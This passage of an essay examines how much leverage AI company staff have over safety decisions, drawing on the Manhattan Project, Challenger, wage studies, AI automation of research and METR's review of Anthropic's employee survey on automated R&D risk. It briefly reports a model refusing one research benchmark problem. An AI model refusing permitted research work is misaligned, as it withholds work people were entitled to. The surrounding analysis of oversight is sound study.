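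In July Compton had the Chicago scientists polled. The results appear in a memo by the chemist who ran the vote, Daniels (1945), *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*:

| What to do with the bomb | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use it in whatever way would best force a quick surrender with few American casualties | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
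| Demonstrate it in America to Japanese representatives, then give a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate it publicly, but don't use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

About two-thirds of the eligible scientists voted. Roughly 85% of the voters wanted something other than immediate full use, but only 13% ruled out military use altogether. The most popular option was ambiguous, since one voter could have pictured an explosion over an empty bay and another the destruction of a military base. An official who favored dropping the bomb could add the first two rows and report that 61% supported military use in Japan.

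Leo Szilard, who had helped write the Franck Report, also organised *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945). He and 69 colleagues asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender on terms made public in detail. They dated it July 17, the day after the first successful test. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's page *Szilard Petition*, neither the president nor the secretary of war saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6.

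By then the signers could not have stopped the attack by refusing to work, because the army already had its bombs. They would have had far more power a year earlier, but they did not want to use that power while they still feared Germany. Someone in the project's administration later sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and noted when many of them had left their jobs. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, infers that officials used these lists to retaliate.

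### Objections that leave no record

Managers may listen to their staff more often than these cases suggest, because investigators study disasters. Suppose engineers object to 100 risky launches. Managers listen 95 times and overrule them five times, and one of those five launches ends in disaster. Investigators then find that managers ignored a warning. A reader who knows only that case will think objecting is useless, although it worked 95% of the time.

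The true success rate could also be much lower. If managers had listened to the engineers five times and overruled them 95 times, with one disaster, the public would have read the same report, because people forget launches that go well despite a warning as easily as launches that somebody stops.

The commission records that the NASA team in charge called off Challenger's launch on January 27, the day before the disaster, because of high crosswinds. Hardly anyone would remember this if the shuttle had flown safely the next day. It was a modest success, since nobody had to defy a manager and nobody knows whether the shuttle would have crashed in the wind.

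On the 27th the team had the authority to stop and a danger that was easy to measure, but on the 28th NASA had no launch rule about the temperature of the joints. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters, objected to creating one on the eve of a launch, saying it might delay the flight until April. The launch director testified that he expected such a limit to be in the launch rules, which he used for most of his decisions. If NASA had agreed on a limit in advance, as Anthropic did with its original promise to pause, the engineers would not have needed to win an argument late at night.

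### Giving up pay for one's values

Wages can show how much pay many people will give up to avoid work they dislike. In *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (2024), Schneider, Brun and Weber asked people in Switzerland how immoral they considered various industries, and compared the answers with tens of thousands of workers' wages. Hourly pay was 7.4% to 14.8% higher for each standard deviation increase in perceived immorality, depending on which industries they included and who rated them. They adjusted for differences such as age, experience and industry size, but some other feature of these industries could still explain the higher pay.

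To isolate the effect of morality, the researchers created small labor markets among 240 participants. Participants first played a dice game in which they could lie for money at another person's expense, and 66 did. They then competed over 15 rounds for jobs advising a client. The job in some markets was to give honest advice, while in others it was to tell a lie that would probably cost the client money and reduce a donation for treating children with malaria.

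The honest job paid roughly 3 Swiss francs, and pay in the dishonest markets averaged about 2.6 francs more per job. People who had lied in the dice game offered to do the dishonest job 91% of the time. The others offered 62% of the time, and about a fifth of them never offered to do it. The two groups behaved alike when the job was honest.

A second experiment tested whether people refuse harmful work only when refusing does some good. The job involved spreading a false statement about gun deaths and moving donations from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association. Computer-controlled workers filled any job that people turned down, so refusing didn't prevent the harm. Someone who took the job could reduce the harm by giving up a little pay. People with stronger moral concerns still tended to avoid the job, although anyone who cared only about results should have wanted it.

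An employee may refuse a task because she doesn't want to take part, even if she knows a colleague would take it over. Such refusals make staff more likely to act, but they don't make the company any more likely to change course. If the most scrupulous people stay away, they also give up the chance to reduce the harm from inside.

Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, studied the opposite case, in which people accept less pay from an employer they approve of. She ran two experiments on websites where people look for short jobs, and the applicants did not know they were taking part in research.

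In the first experiment, 434 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk named the lowest payment, up to 30 cents, that they would accept for a one-minute task. Those who had read about the employer's donations to charity asked for about 12% less on average, a difference that was only marginally significant. The effect was much larger among workers with perfect ratings. Without the message about donations, they asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, and reading it removed about 6 cents of that premium. If the same is true of AI researchers, the people hardest to replace may also care most about their employer's conduct, but a one-minute task is weak evidence for that.

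In the second experiment, 79 people bid for data-entry work at a real start-up. Applicants who read that the company aimed to be socially responsible asked for $73 on average, and the others asked for $131, so the message lowered bids by 44%. When Burbano excluded extreme bids, the difference shrank from $58 to about $30. She also surveyed workers in the first experiment, and those who took the donations as a sign that the employer would treat them well asked for less. Some of them may therefore have accepted lower pay because they expected fair treatment, rather than because of their values.

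A company may have no trouble staffing work that many people would give up pay to avoid. Suppose 100 engineers can each earn $400,000 elsewhere. Thirty don't mind working for a reckless company, 40 want an extra $50,000 to do it, and 30 refuse at any price. Seventy of the 100 would give up money to avoid the job, yet the company can still hire 30 people at $400,000, or 70 if it pays everyone $450,000.

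Selective hiring could work the same way at AI companies, but these studies concern people who know what a job involves before they take it. Staff who joined a careful company that later abandoned its safeguards would not have known about the change when they took the job. They might resist most strongly soon after the change, before the objectors leave and the company hires people who don't mind.

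### How an AI catastrophe differs

AI staff should have a stronger motive to resist than Thiokol's engineers, none of whom was aboard Challenger, because an AI catastrophe would kill the staff too. But the astronauts were particular people who would be sitting on the rocket the next morning, whereas a 2% chance of extinction is abstract. Almost all the Manhattan Project's scientists kept working even though, according to the Franck Report, everyone familiar with the bomb lived with a vision of sudden destruction in their own country's cities. They continued partly because they expected that danger to come from other countries' bombs in later years.

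AI staff can also speak much more freely than scientists in wartime. Szilard's petition went through official channels and did not reach the president in time, while Jacob Coxon reached millions within days by posting online. Even so, an employee who knows about a secret test result may be almost as restricted as Boeing's engineers were.

The largest difference may be that some AI companies publicly admit their product might end humanity, which few other employers do. Anthropic's staff don't need Boisjoly's courage to raise the subject, but their managers can reply that they have already taken the risk into account.

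People can get used to a danger that they openly acknowledge. The commission found that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the fault in the joints, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. Mulloy argued against a new temperature limit by pointing out that the shuttle had flown successfully 24 times without one. A manager at an AI company could likewise argue against a new safeguard by pointing out that the company had released all its earlier models successfully without it.

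## What staff influence rests on, and whether it will last

Morton Thiokol could ignore its engineers' advice, but it needed them to build rockets. AI companies are giving more of their engineering to their own models. If that continues, staff may no longer be able to slow a company down by leaving. Rapid hiring and stock-market listings are also changing their position, though formal rights could replace some of the influence they lose.

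### How much of the research AI does

Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributed at Anthropic in September 2026, according to the company's stock-market filing, as reported in LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). But writing code is only part of the job. Claude was already writing a large majority of the code in August, yet Anthropic did not believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

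Anthropic has also estimated that Claude led, rather than just carried out, 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

Choosing the right experiments is one of the skills that make senior researchers hard to replace. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill by giving 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems, with at least two experts on each. The model or expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate AI agent wrote the code and ran it on a single chip for up to 40 hours.

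Claude Opus 5.5 used chip time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt at each problem, at about a thirtieth of the cost. If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain score, the model would need about 17. The margin of error is wide (1.15 to 4.37), but even at the low end the model was more efficient than the experts. The best models' efficiency ratio had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

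But Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, and they picked ones with quick, easily checked results. A researcher deciding which problem deserves a year of work gets no such feedback. The models' final scores, regardless of the chip time used, had also improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months.

Models seem weaker at judging safety research. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of research proposals. The task is to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced safety researchers preferred. Other human researchers agree with those preferences about 77% of the time. The best model scored 60%, and guessing would give 50%. The two tests measure different things, but they suggest that a company may be able to automate work on making models more capable before it can automate work on making them safe.

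### Whether the threat to leave still works

A threat to resign worries a company only if replacing the person is slow and costly. An essay posted on an online forum in early 2026 argued that this would soon stop being true of safety researchers. If AI can do 40% of a junior researcher's job, and that share keeps rising quickly, the company has less reason each year to fear losing her. The author expected the shortage of safety researchers to last perhaps another 12 to 18 months, and thought people had about 12 months to build lasting safeguards before stock-market listings and competition made that impossible. The author proposed tying safety to sales, for instance through the way business customers certify AI systems.

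One reader replied that if companies fund safety research only to please the star researchers who make models more capable, automating safety research would change nothing. In this reader's view, only automating the star researchers would matter, and by then it would be too late to do anything. Another reader flatly rejected the idea that safety researchers have no leverage.

Anthropic, at least, intends to automate the work of star employees too. Mowshowitz concludes from its filing that its business plan centers on AI that improves AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not build this.

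Automation could make the remaining experts more powerful for a while. If models do all the routine work, the company's whole output depends on the few people who set its direction, and losing one of them does far more damage than it used to. But the company chooses those people, and a small group is less likely to include an objector.

Supervision still needs people. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that human review of code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. It also described an internal experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

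However, reviewers have less influence over a company than builders do. The company can't train a model if the people who train it leave, but it can still release one unchecked if the reviewers leave, and a company abandoning safety might want to do that anyway.

### What losing 50 researchers costs

Suppose a company has 200 researchers who each finish one project a year, and replacing any of them takes six months. If 50 resign over a release, the company loses 25 projects, an eighth of its yearly output. That is about six weeks of progress, which could be enough to lose a close race.

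Now suppose models can do half of each project, so that a researcher finishes one in six months. What the resignations cost depends on what limits the company:

- Chips: if the company has computing power for only 200 projects a year, 100 researchers can handle them all. When 50 leave, the other 150 still have time to spare, and the company loses nothing.
- People: if the company has computing power for 400 projects a year, all 200 researchers are busy. Losing 50 of them for six months costs 50 projects, which is still an eighth of its yearly output. The delay is still six weeks, but a rival with similar models now gets twice as far in that time.

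So the same models could make a mass resignation harmless at a company short of chips and more damaging at one short of people. Chips probably limit Anthropic at least as much as people do. Zinner puts its long-term spending commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. When chips are scarce, a company most values researchers who waste few experiments, and Opus 5.5 beat the experts at that skill.

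The example treats all researchers alike. If the 50 included the only ten who could rescue a failing training run, the company might lose months even if it were short of chips. AI models could also make replacement faster, because a less experienced recruit could do the job with a model's help. If replacement took three months instead of six, the company short of people would lose 25 projects instead of 50.

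Models sometimes refuse work as well. Opus 5.5 refused one of Jaffe and Sherburn's eight problems, so they scored it on the other seven. But a company can retrain a model that refuses, which it can't do to an employee.

### Growth

Anthropic has grown so fast that the early employees who shaped its habits are now a minority. Brookings warns that new hires may be more enamored with their employer and more hesitant to raise concerns, and it urges colleagues who care about AI's risks to share their beliefs with them. That is harder when each experienced employee has four or five newcomers to persuade.

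Staff also find it harder to act together in a larger company. The 747 people who signed the November 2023 letter were almost all of OpenAI's employees. In a company of 4,500, they would be about 17%, and managers could call them a minority.

### Going public

Anthropic's listing added many outside owners but gave them little say. In its filing, the company warns that holders of ordinary shares generally can't affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote," Lichtenberg reports. They can still sell, which lowers the share price and the wealth of every employee who holds stock.

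The company also has to pay about $70.7 billion of its commitments in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, according to Zinner. Mowshowitz gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion. A full year at that rate would bring in $67.2 billion, which would not cover those commitments.

In the short run, though, the listing makes caution easier to afford. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from selling shares, enough to delay a model for some months without running out of cash. A delay of several years would be much harder, because the company orders computing power long before it expects to use it.

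Preparing for a listing can also give a company reason to revisit its promises about who controls it. One critic told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify their October 2025 agreement should its structure prevent a listing at a reasonable price. Staff who joined because of nonprofit control would then have to defend it again, just as their own shares were about to become easy to sell.

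The listing also makes it easier for staff to sell their shares and resign. Existing shareholders sold only about $2 billion of stock in Anthropic's offering, so most of the selling is probably still to come. Early employees usually have the most to sell. If Samuel Marks is right that Anthropic's senior employees are the most concerned about AI, the listing could help the company's strongest internal critics retire.

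### Formal channels

Rights that don't depend on scarcity could outlast it. Some of them exist already, while others are only proposals:

| Channel | Status in December 2026 | What it gives staff |
|---|---|---|
| Director elected by staff | Proposed | One vote on the board |
| Works council | Proposed for AI companies | A right to advise managers |
| Employee share class | Exists at Anthropic | Votes on certain limited matters |
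| Protected internal reporting | California law requires it of large developers | A way to raise an alarm |
| Staff judgments in safety decisions | In use at Anthropic | Some influence over how the company rates a model's danger |

Under the arrangements Anthropic has made public this autumn, its board has never had a seat for staff. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that before the listing, common shareholders elected two of the seven directors, preferred investors elected one, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elected four. The listing changed who elects three of the directors, but it didn't give staff a seat.

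A director elected by staff could take a warning straight to the board, whereas the Thiokol engineers' objections stopped two levels below the top at NASA. But one director can't outvote the rest, and staff might not choose a cautious one. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees would almost certainly have elected someone who wanted Sam Altman reinstated.

A works council would have no veto, but it could be useful if the company had to consult it before every major release. Staff would then hear of a plan in time to object.

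Anthropic's employee shares carry a vote on what Popular AI calls "specified protections," so they don't give staff a general say over releases. Staff who own ordinary shares might gain influence if the founders disagreed. Lichtenberg reports that when most of the founders can't agree on how to use their controlling share, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. Even then, employees would vote alongside the public.

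Internal reporting has the firmest legal basis of these channels, but it gives staff no power to stop a release.

### A survey of 16 employees

At Anthropic, staff opinion has already helped the company judge how dangerous a model is. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most tests of this ability had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's use of the survey.

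The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five of the 16 participants did not at first choose the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)." Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

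METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. But an employee may find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than in a survey, and Anthropic questioned only people whose answers implied a higher risk. The survey's wording could also have influenced participants. It asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months, and told them their answers would help determine whether the model needed a higher safety classification.

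The answer options were also too coarse. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen the lowest option, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance," surveying more people and using neutral wording. It also doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their own work, because its earlier experiments with software developers had shown that this is hard.

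METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the original report, including METR's own tests and the months in which customers had used the model without automating any important field of research. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

The survey gave these employees a kind of influence that no open letter has provided. If more of them had stood by an alarming answer, Anthropic would have found it difficult to rule out the higher classification. This influence could grow as more of the tests become too easy for models, because companies will have to rely more on judgment. But it depends on the company, which selects the participants, writes the questions and decides whom to contact again.

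Outside reviewers can make it harder for a company to disregard its staff's views. For an earlier review of a report on sabotage by AI, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of criticisms written by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. Managers who ignored such criticism would know that an outsider had read it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review of the February report but did not. METR wants to limit the company's control over future reviews to removing sensitive information. A reviewer could go further by surveying staff itself, choosing the participants and keeping their names from the company.
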